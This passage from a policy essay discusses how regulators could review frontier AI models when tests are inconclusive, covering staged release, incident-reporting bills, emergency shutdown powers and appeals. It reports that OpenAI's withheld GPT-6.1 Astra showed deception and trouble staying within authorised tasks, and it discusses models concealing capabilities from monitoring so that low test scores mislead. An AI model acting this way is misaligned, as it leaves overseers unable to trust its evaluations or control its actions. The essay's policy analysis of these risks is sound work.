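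A regulator could reduce this risk by giving one team the job of arguing that the model is dangerous. The team would need access to the model as well as the document, because the document is unlikely to cover attacks the developer didn't think of. The regulator should also ask the developer what result would have made it abandon its claim. If the developer can't name one, the evidence doesn't strongly support the claim.

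### Release in stages and incident reports

Even a careful review can be wrong, so a regulator may want to limit who can use a model at first, as Anthropic limits Mythos to approved users. A company can make a similar argument under Annex XI, which lets it omit some tests if people have little contact with the substance.

A first stage of release without serious problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 people use a model for a month and none has a serious problem, the regulator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 users in 1,000 would have one. Among 100 million users, that could still be 300,000 people. Approved users are also the least likely to misuse the model, so a first stage is better at revealing unintended behaviour than at showing what a criminal could do. A first stage is also useful only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible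 once anyone can download it.

After a wider release, the regulator depends on incident reports, which state laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover. In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would count deception by a model as a critical safety incident only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a planned evaluation and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's list of critical safety incidents also includes stolen models and loss of control.

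A separate House bill on emergency shutdowns would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, an incident includes unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes a model concealing a capability from monitoring, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

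Reports of concealment would be especially useful for correcting tests. If a model turns out to have hidden an ability, the regulator knows that an earlier low score was wrong and that other models may have passed the same test in the same way. The regulator should then review those results again without waiting for an incident with each model. Fifteen days is a long time to wait for such a report when millions of people are using the model.

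### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Reuters also reported that The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

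OpenAI couldn't have settled the matter from the scores alone. It had to decide how much deception was too much, whether more training would fix it, and whether a narrow failure was worth giving up a release planned for October. It had also strengthened its alignment thresholds that summer, so a model that narrowly failed in September might have passed in June. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company made this change during a two-week pause in some training, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

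The decision also shows a risk of read-across between AI models. The new model's name suggests a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. A regulator that inferred the new model's behaviour from the old one's would probably have approved it. Read-across may be safer for AI models' abilities, which a small update seldom removes, than for their good behaviour, which further training can damage.

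OpenAI deserves some credit for holding back a finished model when no law required it to. But a regulator can't learn from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, how far short the model fell or who could have overruled the decision. Holding the model back may also have done OpenAI little harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that would have to wait a year for its next model might judge a narrow failure differently.

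### Powers to block a model

The SAFE AI Act would give this decision to the government in the most serious cases. Hashim and colleagues report that under the discussion draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model. That power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

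For those 18 months, the Secretary would have the power to stop a model but no federal safety standards to measure it against, and no evaluators inside the companies. The Secretary would have to base an emergency order on voluntary tests, incident reports, intelligence and the developer's own account. Having this power is probably better than having none, but the government's judgement would be least informed during this period.

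Whether the Secretary can act on an inconclusive test also depends on the wording of the trigger. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). An inconclusive test shows only that nobody can rule out such a danger. If courts read the phrase strictly, the Secretary could act after a model had begun attacking computer networks, but perhaps not when evaluators suspected that it could.

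Other proposals differ in what happens if nobody has a valid result:

- Senator Maria Cantwell would keep a model off the market until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards, according to Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).
- Under a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, CAISI would have to evaluate each model but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.
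- A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

A missing or inadequate test delays the developer under Cantwell's approach but leaves the public to bear the risk under the blueprint. A developer in a hurry would have little reason to help CAISI finish on time if it could release its model anyway.

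No evaluation produces an estimate of deaths, so Anthropic's threshold only looks more objective. Officials would have to guess how many people might use a model in an attack, how many would succeed and how bad the results would be. A developer could dispute every guess. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

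A power to halt a model is useful only if someone can carry out the order. The House bill on emergency shutdowns would require developers to keep the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users. Ignoring an emergency order would bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That would hurt most companies, but it would hurt less for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in about $55 million a day.

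### Unpredictable decisions and political pressure

Developers object that they can't plan around an official's opinion. A company may spend a year and billions of dollars on a model, then learn that the official finds its safety case unconvincing. The official may also be under pressure from a rival company, from voters after a frightening incident, or from a president who wants to stay ahead of China. A test with a fixed pass mark at least applies the same standard to everyone.

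Current US policy partly supports the objection. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. A developer can't easily comply with criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally.

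If the test no longer works, a fixed pass mark still relies on the judgement of whoever chose it, who had less information at the time. It is better to constrain officials' judgement, starting with published criteria. The regulator could say in advance which dangers it will consider, what counts as independent evidence, and which safeguards it will normally require when a result is inconclusive. Developers could then prepare for the likely decisions, even if they couldn't predict every one.

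Written reasons would help a regulator resist political pressure, because an official who has to explain why one company's model passed and a similar one failed will find it harder to do anyone a favour. The regulator should include what evidence would change its decision, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's judgement on weapons expertise. Some details would have to stay secret, but an inspector general or a court could read the full version.

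The right of appeal is harder to transfer from chemicals regulation to AI. A company has three months to appeal a European Chemicals Agency decision to the agency's Board of Appeal, and the appeal suspends the decision. That is reasonable when the decision orders another study. But if an appeal suspended an order blocking an AI model, the developer could release the model before the ruling and make the case pointless. The block should therefore stay in place during the appeal, and the appeal body should have to rule within weeks.

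Appeals also tend to correct only wrongful refusals, because a developer has no reason to challenge an approval that was too generous. Animal protection groups have intervened in some chemical appeals, and an AI law could similarly let qualified outsiders contest an approval. The law might require them to show a specific flaw in the evidence first, so that rivals couldn't use the process to cause delays.

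Every decision made without a valid test should have a review date. At the rate of progress METR reports, a decision could be badly out of date after a year. If the regulator misses the date, extra safeguards could continue, because they cost the developer relatively little. An outright block is more difficult, because letting it lapse could release a dangerous model just because the regulator was short of staff, while letting it continue would allow officials to ban a model by doing nothing. A short automatic extension, followed by a hearing before a judge, would limit both risks.
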